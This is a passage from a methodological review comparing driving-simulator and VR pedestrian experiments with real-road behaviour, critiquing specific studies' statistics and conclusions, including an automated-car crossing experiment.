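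In *De voertuigsimulator van IZF TNO*, an early progress report on the same simulator, Blaauw, van der Horst and Godthelp had found that lane keeping in the simulator differed from lane keeping on the road in both relative and absolute terms. They recommended adjusting the simulator to respond more like the car. If the team did so before the 1982 study, that may be why lane keeping showed relative validity then.

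### What a count of valid simulators means

*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 studies that directly compared driving in a simulator with driving on the road. Their measures included average speed, variation in speed, position in the lane, number of errors and overall performance. Roughly half of the studies reached absolute or relative validity, a third failed to, and a sixth had no clear result.

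Wynne and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about what counts as real-world driving. Definitions of validity also vary, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a simulator has an even chance of being valid. *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2015) traces how the meaning of relative validity has changed. Blaauw required only that the differences between conditions have the same order and direction in both settings, while some later researchers also required them to be the same size. *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* (Groeger and Murphy, 2020) equates relative validity with a correlation between simulator and road.

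Whether a simulator passes a test of relative validity can depend on the definition used. Klüver and colleagues timed drivers on five kinds of task with an in-car system, such as tuning the radio or entering an address. The tasks ranked in the same order from quickest to slowest on the road and in the team's two moving-base set-ups, so those simulators pass by Blaauw's rule. But the differences between tasks varied in size between settings, and this interaction was significant (p < 0.001). A researcher who treats a significant interaction as a failure, as Knapper and colleagues do, would conclude from the same data that the simulators fail. Klüver and colleagues accepted relative validity because the interaction explained less than 1% of the variation in task times. That is sensible, but it departs from their own requirement that the differences be numerically identical.

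Absolute validity is just as hard to establish. Groeger and Murphy count only six studies that demonstrated it among the 33 in the 2011 review by Mullen and colleagues, meaning that the researchers found no statistically reliable difference between the simulator and the road. Some of those six may have been too small to detect one.

The review also gives no simple answer on whether more expensive simulators do better. Knapper and colleagues list 16 earlier speed studies. Nine of the eleven that used fixed-base simulators reached at least relative validity, compared with two of the five that used moving ones. These counts can't settle the question, because the studies set different tasks. One of the moving simulators that failed was tested on sleepy drivers at night, and another on how fast people enter curves. Knapper and colleagues also had to infer many of the verdicts, because the original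 papers did not state them. Researchers have to give several simulators the same task to find out whether the more expensive ones do better.

### Five simulators and one motorway

Klüver and colleagues, most of whom worked at the car maker Daimler, ran a study there comparing five simulator set-ups with a Mercedes S-Class on a German motorway. Each of the 310 participants drove in only one setting, with about 50 people per setting, so the study could not compare the same driver in a simulator and on the road. It makes up for this by giving everyone the same task. Participants followed a car travelling at 90 km/h and tried to stay 50 metres behind it while carrying out 20 short tasks on the in-car system.

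Two of the set-ups used the same machine, a dome that slides along a 12.5-metre rail. The mock-up car inside the dome could be turned so that the rail reproduced either sideways movement or acceleration and braking. The other three simulators did not move. The table shows the team's regression estimates, converted into percentage differences from the real car.

| Setting | Weaving in the lane | Variation in time gap to the car ahead | Time to finish a task |
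|---|---|---|---|
| Real car on the motorway | 15.7 cm | 0.12 s | 26.7 s |
| Moving, rail used for sideways motion | −10% | +53% | +11% |
| Moving, rail used for acceleration and braking | +10% | +47% | +14% |
| Fixed, 220° view | +30% | +95% | +14% |
| Fixed, 82° view | +44% | +114% | +21% |
| Fixed, three flat screens, no car body | +36% | +83% | +21% |

Motion made the largest difference. Drivers who look down at a menu can still feel a real car or a moving simulator start to drift, but in a fixed simulator they get no information about the road until they look up. A wider view helped a little, and sitting in a full car body instead of at a dashboard did not help.

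Klüver and colleagues concluded that both moving set-ups had absolute validity for weaving, though they considered the result for the first debatable. The evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because for the second set-up they relied on a non-significant difference (p = 0.073) whose 95% interval runs from about 1% less weaving than on the road to 21% more. An engineer could use the figure if an error of a fifth is acceptable, but not if the work needs 5% accuracy.

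No simulator reproduced how steadily people followed the car ahead. Traffic may be part of the reason. On the motorway, drivers kept closer to the lead car, perhaps to stop others from cutting in, which the team had programmed the simulated cars never to do. Shorter gaps tend to vary less.

The fixed simulators exaggerated differences between people as well. Drivers aged about 55 weaved more there than drivers aged about 46, and the older women weaved most, but age and sex made little difference on the road and in the moving simulators. A company that tested a new menu only in a fixed simulator might therefore decide that it was dangerous for older women when the simulator caused most of the difficulty. The pattern is uncertain because each setting had only 14 to 20 women, though Klüver and colleagues cite an earlier study by Reed and Green that found something similar.

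### Speed and distraction

Knapper and colleagues compared the speeds of sixteen drivers on the road and in a simulator. The drivers covered a 42-kilometre route around The Hague twice in a real car and twice in a simulated version of the route. On some stretches they found their way with a paper map or a navigation system, on others they answered questions over the phone, and on the rest they drove without an extra task.

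When they simply drove, people went faster in the simulator. In town, where the limit was 50 km/h, they averaged 51.6 km/h in the simulator and about 44.7 km/h on the road. On the motorway, they averaged 104.3 km/h in the simulator and 101.0 km/h on the road. Knapper and colleagues suggest that speedometers explain some of this, since a real car might show 100 km/h when its true speed is 95, while the simulator recorded the speed it displayed. An error of that size would account for the whole motorway gap but only about a third of the gap in town. The real car also carried two observers, one of whom was assessing whether the driver's speed was correct, which may have made people more careful.

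The team nevertheless concluded that the simulator had relative validity for the effects of distraction. Some results support this. Drivers made almost no wrong turns with the navigation system in either setting, and with the paper map they made 1.5 on the road and 1.44 in the simulator. The speed results support it less well. Drivers went 2.5 km/h faster with the map than with the navigation system on the road, but only 0.7 km/h faster in the simulator. Knapper and colleagues counted this as agreement because the interaction was not significant, but with 16 people that is weak evidence of agreement. Four interactions for the effect of phone conversations on average speed were also non-significant, two of them only just (p = 0.052 and 0.075). On the fastest stretch, phoning made drivers' speed more variable in the simulator but hardly at all on the road, and this interaction was significant.

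Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment itself. Drivers held the phone in the simulator but used a hands-free set in the car. On the road they always had the navigation system on the first drive and the map on the second, so they knew the route better when they used the map. The road drives were part of a larger European project, which limited what the team could change.

In *Calibration trials of TRL driving simulator*, Duncan had members of the public alternate between a real test track and a computer copy of it, with two half-hour sessions in each. Of these drivers, 47 produced usable data in both. They did simple tasks such as holding a speed without a speedometer, keeping in lane and reacting to a display in the car. A closed track removes the traffic and route changes that complicate the Dutch results, but researchers learn less about ordinary driving from it.

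### Judging individual drivers

A simulator needs criterion validity to serve as a driving test, and truck schools have a strong interest in using one that way. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, 65 trainees at a Delaware college took the same driving tests in a real truck and in a simulator. Half had practised only in real trucks, and the other half had done 58% of their practice in the simulator.

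The trainees left their lane about two and a half times as often in the simulator as on the road. The two groups had similar rates in the simulator, 0.49 and 0.47 departures a minute, even though one had practised there for 32 hours. But one simulator-trained driver left the lane 7.56 times a minute, and without that driver the group's average would fall to about 0.23, close to its 0.21 on the road. Without its worst driver, the group trained in real trucks would still average 0.40 in the simulator, compared with 0.17 on the road. Practice may therefore have removed most of the gap for most drivers, but this inference relies on one driver's data and is not proof.

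The truck and simulator scores for reversing and parking were further apart. Trainees who had practised only in real trucks scored 96.7% in the truck and 61.1% in the simulator. Those who had practised in the simulator scored 96.5% in the truck and 79.9% in the simulator. On the road test, only four of the 22 correlations that the researchers could calculate between trainees' simulator and truck scores on particular skills were significant.

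The researchers concluded that the simulator was not a good place to test drivers. It did train them well, though. The simulator-trained group scored 88.9% on the road test in a real truck, against 89.1% for the others. People can learn useful skills in a simulator even if their performance there does not reliably predict how they will drive.

Groeger and Murphy tested more directly whether driving in a simulator predicts driving on the road. Thirty experienced drivers each drove for about half an hour in a full-sized simulator, in a desktop one and on real roads, in an order that varied between drivers. Both simulators ran the same software, with seven driving tasks such as following a car, taking bends and reacting to a pedestrian. On the road, a professional assessor recorded errors using the marking scheme of the Irish driving test. Nineteen drivers would have failed, eleven for at least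 one dangerous error and eight others for too many serious ones.

Drivers who did well in one simulator tended to do well in the other, with a correlation of 0.63 between their overall scores. But these scores barely correlated with the number of errors on the road (0.05 for the desktop simulator and 0.11 for the full-sized one). People who would have failed the driving test were not significantly worse at any of the simulated tasks. The agreement between the simulators is therefore poor evidence of validity, since two simulators running the same software can share the same faults.

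The study is weaker evidence against simulators than those correlations suggest. With 30 drivers, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.45. The simulator and road tests also measured different things, since the simulators recorded reaction times, speeds and lane position while the assessor noted faults such as poor use of mirrors. Groeger and Murphy also found that driving is hardly a single skill. Performance on one simulated task was a poor guide to performance on most of the others, and only 5 of 36 pairs of error types on the road were correlated. An overall score that adds up unrelated abilities may predict road driving poorly even if each ability carries over well from the simulator.

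Other studies disagree about how well simulator driving predicts driving on the road. In a student thesis, Kotilainen found that a set of simulator measures explained 64% of the differences in how well people drove on the road, with left turns and joining a motorway among the most useful situations. This figure is probably too high, because a regression with many possible predictors tends to fit the drivers it was built on better than new ones. *Screening Fitness to Drive After Stroke Across Demographic Subgroups*, a 2025 review, reports an early British study in which simulator and road verdicts on 38 stroke survivors agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The 2026 study *Impact of left vs. right hemisphere stroke on driving* justifies using a simulator by citing a report of 91% accuracy in predicting performance on the road. That percentage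 means little without the pass rate, because if nine in ten drivers pass, predicting that everyone will pass is 90% accurate.

### Cars that steer

Almost all of this evidence concerns people doing the driving themselves. When a car does some of the steering, researchers also want to know how the driver feels about its actions. In *Validation of a Driving Simulator for Research Into Human Factors Issues* (Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues, 2019), 20 people rated how safe they felt, and how willing they were to resume control of an automated car, in matching situations on the road and in a simulator. Studies of what drivers do when they have to take over need a different design.

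Wei, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development*, tested two common kinds of driver assistance (ADAS). One steers the car back when it is about to leave its lane, and the other steers continuously to keep it in the middle. Twenty-two professional test drivers tried both systems on a straight stretch of a proving ground, then in a simulator with a moving platform and a 250-degree view. The simulator ran the same control code as the car. After five repetitions, drivers rated each system on driver interaction, safety and performance, and on more detailed points.

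None of the three main ratings differed significantly between car and simulator for either system, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the simulator had absolute validity for those ratings. Three detailed ratings did differ. Drivers rated the lane-departure system as weaker and easier to override in the simulator, and the lane-centring system as more consistent. The difference in consistency may come from the road, since several drivers noticed that the real car behaved differently on the left and right sides of the lane. The team suspects that the real road sloped sideways, unlike the simulated one.

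The evidence for absolute validity is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. Wei and colleagues inferred that results from the simulator and the road agreed because the differences were not significant, but they tested only 22 people. They also note that the difference in rated performance was moderate in size for the lane-centring system. All the drivers tried the real car first, so their opinion of it may have carried over to the simulator.

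Drivers sometimes gave similar ratings in the simulator and on the road for different reasons. For the lane-departure system, how far the car seemed to cross the line explained 42% of the variation in how safe drivers felt in the simulator and none of it in the real car. Reducing the overshoot because simulator drivers disliked it might therefore make no difference to drivers on the road. The reasons were more consistent for the lane-centring system, where steadier behaviour made drivers feel safer in both settings.

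*Steering Feedback in Dynamic Driving Simulators* (2025) describes a similar comparison from the same German research institute. Participants drove one lap in a real car and then four laps in a simulator, each with a different version of the car, and rated each lap immediately after driving it. The researchers randomised the order of the four versions and did not tell participants which was which. These steps make the comparison among versions fair, but they do not help the comparison with the real car, which always came first.

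Ratings suit a manufacturer that wants to tune how a system feels. They do not show whether drivers will stop watching the road once the car steers for them, and professional testers are the wrong people to study for this because their job is to pay attention.

### Which measures carry over

Across these studies, simulators best reproduce what people decide and how long a task takes. In the Dutch study, wrong turns in the simulator closely matched those on the road, and tasks on the in-car system took 11% to 21% longer in Daimler's simulators than on the road. Klüver and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2010), who compared three ways to enter an address and found that a fixed-base simulator had absolute validity for where drivers looked and how long they took, but only relative validity for control of the car.

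Average speed tends to be a few km/h higher in simulators than in real driving, but the difference varies with the road. Knapper and colleagues list one study in which people drove at realistic speeds on demanding stretches but too fast in the gentlest curves, and another in which they entered easy curves too fast and difficult ones too slowly. A single speed correction for the whole simulator would therefore be wrong on most roads.

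Simulators reproduce drivers' fine control of the car least well, at least without motion. Lane keeping can match the road much more closely in a moving simulator, but even in Daimler's, drivers did not follow another car as steadily or unsteadily as they do on the road. Effort may differ too. In one study that Klüver and colleagues summarise, physiological signs of workload and steering effort were higher on the road than in either a fixed or a moving simulator, though the results were otherwise broadly consistent.

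### What the road half leaves out

All of these comparisons are limited because the researchers deliberately kept the road driving uneventful. Klüver and colleagues put a professional driving instructor in the passenger seat, and whenever another car cut in, they stopped the task and repeated it later. Knapper and colleagues removed road works and traffic jams from their road data, and some "crashes" from their simulator data. Both decisions make sense for measuring the effect of a distracting task, but they mean that the published gaps between simulator and road come from calm driving.

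In the simulators in Groeger and Murphy's study, a pedestrian stepped out when the car was two or four seconds away, and drivers failed to respond about 6% of the time. No driver faced this emergency on the real road, where the assessor's car had dual controls. These reactions could therefore be compared only between the two simulators, so the study doesn't show whether people would brake as quickly, or fail to respond as often, in a real car.

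Testing the same drivers in both settings doesn't work well for surprises. A researcher could stage a harmless surprise, such as a foam obstacle on a closed track, in both the simulator and the car, but drivers who have met it once will be watching for it the second time. Alternating the order only moves the problem to the other setting. Researchers therefore have to use different people in each setting, as Klüver and colleagues did for ordinary driving, and they will need many more of them.

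## Pedestrians and automated cars on a real crossing and its virtual copy

When researchers compare driving on real roads and in simulators, they keep the road drives uneventful for safety. This is harder with pedestrians, because the real-world part of the study needs a car heading towards a person on foot. Martín Serrano and colleagues at the University of Alcalá in Spain programmed an automated car to stop every time, without telling the volunteers. They then rebuilt the crossing in the CARLA simulator and compared how people behaved in the real and virtual versions.

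### One crossing, built twice

Eighteen people aged 24 to 62 took part. The real crossing is on the university campus. Parked cars and plants hide the road to the left, so a pedestrian must take two or three steps before seeing oncoming traffic. Each participant stood with their back to the road and was told to turn round when the car was about 40 metres away.

The car approached at 30 km/h and slowed at a constant rate until it stopped in front of the crossing. Sometimes it braked gently, at 0.9 m/s² over about 39 metres, starting at about the moment the participant turned round. At other times it kept its full speed for about another 2.5 seconds, then braked harder, at 1.8 m/s² over about 19 metres.

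The external display was a strip of lights on the front bumper. It glowed red while the car was cruising and turned green once the car had covered 30% of its braking distance. By then the car had slowed to about 25 km/h and was 27 metres from its stopping point under gentle braking or 13 metres under hard braking. Each person did four tasks in random order, one for each combination of gentle or hard braking with the display on or off. Before these tasks, the car drove past once without stopping so that people would not assume it always gave way.

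The team built the virtual street from its layout in OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and added the details by hand. The virtual car was the same model and colour as the real one. Participants wore a headset and body sensors in a space 8 metres long and 3 metres wide, and each step they took moved them one step in the virtual street.

The real and virtual tests may have differed unintentionally. According to *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, the group's separate account of the real crossing, the display turned green as soon as the car began to brake. If only the virtual display waited until the car had covered 30% of its braking distance, the real one turned green 0.8 to 1.6 seconds sooner. That should have made the display more useful in the street than in VR, but the team found the opposite.

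The order of the settings is a bigger worry. Martín Serrano and colleagues randomised the four tasks for each person, but they do not describe alternating which car, real or virtual, people met first. People grow more confident as they repeatedly see the car stop. In the account of the real crossing, 24 of the 32 people said afterwards that they were more confident about meeting an automated car on foot, and only one was less confident. If the participants met the virtual car first, some of their extra caution in VR may come from inexperience. If they met it second, the experiment probably understates the difference between the settings.

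### What the team measured

Two of the measures describe the decision to cross. Crossing initiation time is the time between the pedestrian seeing the car and deciding to cross. It is zero for someone who sets off without having noticed the car. The space gap is the distance between the car and the centre of the crossing when the pedestrian decides to cross.

The team inferred from each person's movement when they decided to cross. If a person had stopped, the team timed the decision at their first visible movement onto the crossing. If they had only slowed down, it was the moment they sped up again, and if they never changed pace, it was the moment they saw the car. The team applied these rules to video from the real car, recorded at ten frames a second, and to the recorded trajectories in VR. The car moves less than a metre between video frames, so the low frame rate cannot have distorted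 the space gap by much.

Gazing time is the total time the person spent looking at the car before and during the crossing. The team says it came from eye-gaze data, but its headset, a Meta Quest 2, does not track eyes. The virtual times are therefore presumably based on head direction and may not be comparable with those from the street.

To measure gait, the team counted strides in a four-second window around the decision and calculated the main frequency of ankle movement. Participants also rated on seven-point scales how safe they had felt, how aggressive the braking had seemed, and how much the display had improved their confidence.

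It is unclear whether the safety question in the 2024 comparison measures how safe people felt. *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2023) had already reported on the virtual crossing alone, also with 18 volunteers. The first question there was how confident people were that the car would stop and yield, and the account of the real crossing gives the same wording. A person can be sure that a car will stop and still feel uneasy in front of it, so if the 2024 comparison reuses those answers, its "safety" ratings measure trust in the car.

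### How people behaved in the two places

The team reported each comparison between street and VR as a "certainty", which is one minus the p-value of a one-sided test. In the table, a high certainty is evidence that people in VR differed from people in the street in the direction named on the left. The team treated all four directions as signs of greater caution in VR and combined them in the bottom row.

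| In VR, people... | Gentle braking, display off | Hard braking, display off | Gentle braking, display on | Hard braking, display on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waited longer before deciding | 95.9% | 88.4% | 67.5% | 33.9% |
| had a smaller space gap | 99.8% | 99.3% | 88.0% | 77.6% |
| felt less safe | 99.4% | 92.2% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| found the braking more aggressive | 67.7% | 87.9% | 58.3% | 30.1% |
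| Combined | 99.9% | 99.7% | 72.5% | 26.4% |

With the display off, people in VR let the car come closer than in the street before they crossed, under both kinds of braking. They also waited longer and felt less safe, but these two differences met the team's 95% threshold only under gentle braking. With the display on, waiting times, space gaps and feelings of safety in VR were all closer to those in the street, and none of the differences in the table met the threshold.

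The difference between the real and virtual crossings may remain when the display is on. The space gap was still smaller in VR in both of those tasks, and 18 people are too few to rule out a difference that would matter to an engineer. An equivalence test might well have been inconclusive.

People looked at the virtual car for longer than the real one in every task, with certainties above 99%, and most of the extra looking happened while they were already crossing. Martín Serrano and colleagues suggest that participants did this because they were curious about the virtual car and entertained by it. The way the researchers measured gaze could also explain some of the difference.

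They also concluded that people walked slightly more slowly in VR in all four tasks, but the evidence for this is weak. A window of about four seconds can only separate rhythms that are at least 0.24 cycles a second apart. With the display off, the main rhythm was 0.73 cycles a second in both settings. With the display on, it was 0.98 in the street and 0.73 in VR, which are adjacent values at that resolution. People took fewer strides in VR in three tasks, but in the fourth, hard braking with the display off, they averaged 2.28 strides in both settings.

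The equipment and the participants also limit how far the results apply. The simulated sensors on the car needed so much computing power that the picture refreshed only 15 to 20 times a second. Half of the participants had never worn a headset, and another third had worn one only once. A smoother display or more experienced users might have produced a smaller gap between the real and virtual crossings.

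### A light that helped more in VR

A company that designs external displays would mainly use such an experiment to learn whether its display works. Relative validity is enough for this purpose, but the Alcalá experiment gives reason to doubt even that.

When the car braked gently, the display led people to cross with a larger space gap, both in the street and in VR. When the car braked hard, the display made a significant difference only in VR. Crossing initiation time followed the same pattern. A company that tested the display only in VR would have concluded that it helps pedestrians decide sooner even when a car brakes late, which the street data do not support.

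The report on the real crossing, which had 32 participants, supports the same conclusion. Izquierdo and colleagues used a different marker there, the moment the pedestrian enters the car's lane. Under hard braking, the display raised people's stated confidence, but they did not enter the lane any earlier. They suggest that when people sense danger, the car's movement influences them more than any light signal. In the 2023 report on the virtual crossing, which used the same marker, people did enter the lane earlier with the display on. The pattern therefore does not depend on how the team inferred decisions, but the reports probably share participants, so this is not an independent confirmation.

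In VR, but not in the street, people felt safer in front of a car that braked hard with its display on than in front of a car that braked gently without one. People in the street also crossed at a significantly larger distance in front of the gently braking car, which favours gentle braking. A manufacturer choosing between a display and software that brakes earlier might have been misled by the VR ratings into choosing the display.

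Whether the display's effect differs between VR and the street should be tested with the interaction between display and setting, which Martín Serrano and colleagues do not report. Estimating it from their published certainties, assuming that the space gaps were equally noisy in all the tasks and that the errors were independent, gives a p-value of about 0.2 under hard braking. That is weak evidence of a difference, though the true p-value could be lower because the same people did all the tasks.

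VR understated the display's effect on the number of strides, which also does not fit the idea that VR exaggerates whatever a display does. In the street, the display added 0.75 strides to the four-second window under gentle braking and 0.66 under hard braking. In VR, it added only 0.31 and 0.44.

I still expect the overstatement to be real, because it shows up in the waiting times, the space gaps and the ratings. Participants also said that the virtual display raised their confidence more than the real one did, at least under gentle braking. The team suspects that the virtual light was more noticeable, and proposes adjusting its brightness to match the real one.

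### What the "certainty" figures mean

To sum up the gap in one number per task, the team used Fisher's method, which adds up the natural logarithms of the p-values:

X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄)

If there is no real difference on any of the measures and the tests are independent, X² follows a chi-square distribution, here with eight degrees of freedom. A large X² then gives a small combined p-value. For hard braking with the display off, the four p-values are 0.116 for waiting time, 0.007 for the space gap, 0.078 for safety and 0.121 for the braking. X² is 23.6 and the combined p-value is 0.0027, and subtracting that from one gives the published 99.7%. The combined evidence looks overwhelming, although only the difference in the space gap is significant by itself.

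This result depends heavily on the assumption that the four measures are independent, which is false here. All four come from the same people in the same few seconds. Two are nearly the same measure because the car's movement was fixed in advance, so anyone who waits longer will find the car closer. Such dependence can matter a lot. If a researcher ran one test, got a p-value of 0.05, and entered it four times as if it were four separate results, Fisher's method would give a combined p-value of 0.002.

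A cruder correction, multiplying the smallest of the four p-values by four, avoids the assumption because it is valid however closely the measures are related. With the display off, it gives about 0.008 for gentle braking and 0.028 for hard braking. Both figures double if a difference in the other direction would also have counted as a finding, which puts hard braking just above the usual 0.05 threshold. So the main result holds for gentle braking and is borderline for hard braking.

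The word "certainty" is also misleading, because one minus a p-value is not the probability that a difference exists. For hard braking with the display on, the team reports 26.4% certainty of more caution in VR and 52.7% certainty of more caution in the street. If these were the probabilities of the two possibilities, they would add up to 100%, not 79%.

The percentages also don't measure the size of the difference between the real and virtual crossings. With the display on and gentle braking, the certainty that the space gap differed was 88%. If the team had tested 72 people instead of 18 and found the same difference in metres, the certainty would have been about 99%. An engineer who wants to correct VR data needs the difference in metres or seconds, with its margin of error.

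The team describes a t-test that compares two separate groups, even though the same people crossed in both settings. If they ran it that way, they gave up the main advantage of a within-subjects design and may have missed real differences, which would weaken their finding.

### Whether a smaller gap means more caution

Martín Serrano and colleagues count a smaller space gap as a sign of caution, since people who hesitate give the car time to come closer. People who wait see more evidence that the car is going to stop, but they have less time to get out of the way if it does not. A car braking at 0.9 m/s² is travelling at about 22 km/h when it is 20 metres from its stopping point and 15 km/h at 10 metres. If its brakes failed, it would reach that point in 3.3 seconds from 20 metres and 2.4 seconds from 10 metres.

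Waiting is clearly safer only if the pedestrian waits until the car has almost stopped. According to the 2023 report, many people did this at the virtual crossing when the car braked hard and the display was off. For people who waited but crossed sooner, whether choosing the smaller gap was cautious depends on how much they trusted the brakes.

If a larger space gap counted as the cautious one, and nothing else changed, the combined certainty that pedestrians were more cautious in VR with the display off would fall from 99.7% to about 91% under hard braking. Under gentle braking it would still be about 98%, because Fisher's method gives small p-values a lot of weight and barely penalises a measure that points the other way.

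This would also matter to anyone training prediction software on the recordings. The training depends on where the car was when the pedestrians stepped out, whether or not they were being careful, and in VR without a display the car was closer.

### Three other comparisons

The Alcalá team used a car that gave way. In the three older comparisons, researchers asked people to judge traffic but not necessarily to walk in front of it, and none of the three included an external display.

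Bhagavathula, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *The Reality of Virtual Reality*, tested the same people in equivalent real and virtual settings. Participants said whether they would cross, estimated the speed and distance of an approaching vehicle, and rated the safety and risk of crossing. According to Schneider and colleagues' summary of the results, fewer people intended to cross in VR than on the test track, where 26.5% did. Participants also thought the vehicles were going faster in VR and felt less present there.

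*Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety* (2020), a report from the same university, describes an experiment so similarly that it is probably the same one. But it reports no statistically significant difference in intention to cross, estimated distance, or perceived safety and risk, only in estimated speed and presence. It concludes that VR can be used to evaluate pedestrian safety at vehicle speeds of up to 25 mph (40 km/h). Both accounts can be true, since a drop in intention may not reach significance in a small sample. However, the recommendation treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence of agreement, and the misjudged speeds are a concern for a tool meant to show when people will cross in front of cars.

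Feldstein and Dyszak had people step back when crossing no longer seemed safe, and measured the time-to-contact at that moment, which is the time the vehicle would need to reach the pedestrian at its current speed. The average was 2.8 seconds in reality and about 2 seconds in VR. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, crossing a lane 3.5 metres wide takes 2.5 seconds, so the average was long enough to cross in reality but not in VR. The order in which people did the two tests made no difference, so the doubt about order in the Alcalá experiment does not apply here.

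They also found that people based their decisions on how long the vehicle would take to arrive in reality, but seemed to base them on its distance in VR, whatever its speed. Judging by distance is dangerous with fast cars. Someone who always steps back when a car is 20 metres away does so 2.4 seconds before it arrives if it is doing 30 km/h, but only 1.4 seconds before if it is doing 50 km/h.

Schneider and colleagues tested different people on a track, in a CAVE and in a headset. Both simulators reproduced the real site, a car park at the Technical University of Munich with a single lane 4.8 metres wide. Two cars passed at 30 or 50 km/h, one to five seconds apart, and each person saw every combination of speed and gap twice. People in VR were less decisive about medium-length gaps. Those on the track mostly accepted four-second gaps, while those in the simulators were more divided, and people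 in the headset also commonly rejected three-second gaps.

People in the simulators also started crossing later than people on the track. With a three-second gap in traffic, people in the CAVE set off 0.44 seconds later when the cars were doing 30 km/h and 0.51 seconds later at 50 km/h. In the headset, the delays were 0.40 and 0.39 seconds. The team corrected for a difference in how the start was measured. On the track, the start was when a leg broke a light beam, but the CAVE recorded only the position of the head. The headset system recorded the head, hips and feet, and the team used its data to work out that head position showed the start about a tenth of a second late. They subtracted this from the simulator times.

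People in the CAVE accepted nearly as many gaps as people on the track but started crossing later in each one, which explains why the CAVE produced so many virtual collisions. On the track, people who accepted a short gap partly compensated by starting early.

Schneider and colleagues asked participants how their behaviour compared with what they would do in the real world. People on the track thought they would take more risks there, while people in the simulators thought they would be more careful. Yet the headset group had accepted fewer gaps in traffic than the track group. Participants' own accounts are therefore a poor guide to whether a simulator changed their behaviour.

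### Where the studies agree and clash

The results appear to conflict. VR made people bolder in Feldstein and Dyszak's experiment, but the headset group was more reluctant to cross in the comparison by Schneider and colleagues. At Alcalá, people hesitated more in VR but crossed when the car was nearer.

Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in VR are slower to commit to any decision, which would resolve much of the conflict. In the step-back task, this hesitation keeps people in place for longer, so the vehicle gets closer and they look reckless. In Schneider and colleagues' task, where people had to step forward, it makes them start late and miss gaps, so they look careful. It also fits the longer waits at Alcalá when the car gave no signal. The green light would then have helped in VR because people who found it hard to decide from the car's movement no longer had to rely on that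 alone.

Slowness cannot explain everything, because a constant delay would cut the time-to-contact by the same amount at every speed and would not make people ignore speed in VR. But people in both of Schneider and colleagues' simulators also accepted more openings when the cars drove faster. A three-second opening is 25 metres long at 30 km/h and 42 metres long at 50 km/h, so someone who judges by distance will find the faster traffic easier to cross. Two teams using different tasks and equipment therefore both found signs that people in VR rely too much on distance. The Alcalá experiment cannot test this, because its car always approached at 30 km/h.

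The studies' results conflict on how fast vehicles seem in VR. Bhagavathula and colleagues found that people overestimate speed in VR, which should make them step back sooner than they do in reality, but Feldstein and Dyszak's participants stepped back later. Bhagavathula and colleagues used slow vehicles, and the two studies used different equipment, so it is hard to tell which result would hold for a modern headset and city traffic.

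The studies agree more on how people felt. People on the track in Munich judged their decisions safer, and a collision less likely, than people in either simulator did. When the display was off, the Alcalá participants also felt safer in the street than in VR. These results fit poorly with the common assumption that people take risks in VR because nothing can hurt them. Most of the people Schneider and colleagues tested in simulators rated a possible collision as at least "dangerous", although no real car was there. In comparisons with unstaged traffic, people also tend to be more reluctant to cross in VR. In one that *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises, pedestrians needed a gap of about 7 seconds in VR and 5.12 seconds on the street.

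The safest inference from these studies is that, with ordinary cars without displays, people will probably set off later in VR than they would in the street. The delay is something like half a second when they have to choose a gap in traffic. Only the Alcalá team compared the same display in both places, so these studies don't support a similar estimate for cars with displays.

### Who was first, and what came after

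Martín Serrano and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first attempt to evaluate whether human behaviour is realistic in a VR set-up for autonomous driving. They are wrong to add that no one had previously assessed the gap in the behaviour of real people within a simulation. The three comparisons above all appeared earlier, and Schneider and colleagues cite a 2008 validation study in which Schwebel, Gaines and Severson compared children's and adults' crossing decisions in a virtual and a real setting.

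The narrower claim about autonomous driving is more defensible, but an earlier study competes with it too. *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* appeared as a preprint in October 2023, before the Alcalá comparison. In that study, 62 people used the VR system and filled in questionnaires about it. Another 290 people then looked at walking paths drawn from above, some from VR and some from real life, and chose which seemed more realistic. This tests whether the data look real to an observer, which is easier to pass than a test of whether the same person behaves the same way in VR and in real life. The Alcalá study seems to be new in combining an automated car that really drove itself, people who really walked in front of it, and a virtual copy of the same place.

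*Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024), the group's next experiment, used conditions that would be hard to reproduce on a real crossing. The harder of its two braking manoeuvres reached 5 m/s², nearly three times the "aggressive" braking on the real crossing, and would stop a car from 30 km/h in 7 metres. Virtual pedestrians also stood at the kerb, and their behaviour varied between tasks. The earlier comparison gives little indication of how much real and virtual behaviour would differ in front of a car that brakes so late.

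Some newer studies still rely on participants' ratings instead of a comparison with a real crossing. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a VR experiment on whether external displays interfere with crossing multi-lane streets, calls its results reliable because participants reported strong presence and little sickness. Most of the Alcalá participants also said they felt as if they were at a real crossing, but with the display off they behaved differently than they did at the real one.

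The sickness scores are hard to interpret. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, every score was below 10 on a scale where scores above 20 indicate a problematic simulator. In *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, a 2026 study of people walking near automated shuttles, the average was 164.5, although no participant reported notable discomfort. Either the two teams calculated the score differently or many participants in the second study felt quite ill without reporting it.

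## Taking back control from an automated car: simulator, test track and motorway

The person in the driver's seat of an automated car may have to start driving at short notice. A simulator used to measure how much notice drivers need must have absolute validity, because the times it produces have to match those in real cars. Nearly all published take-over times come from simulators. The few teams that have run similar experiments in real cars mostly found that people responded faster there, but those experiments also differed from the simulated ones in other ways.

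### The standard experiment

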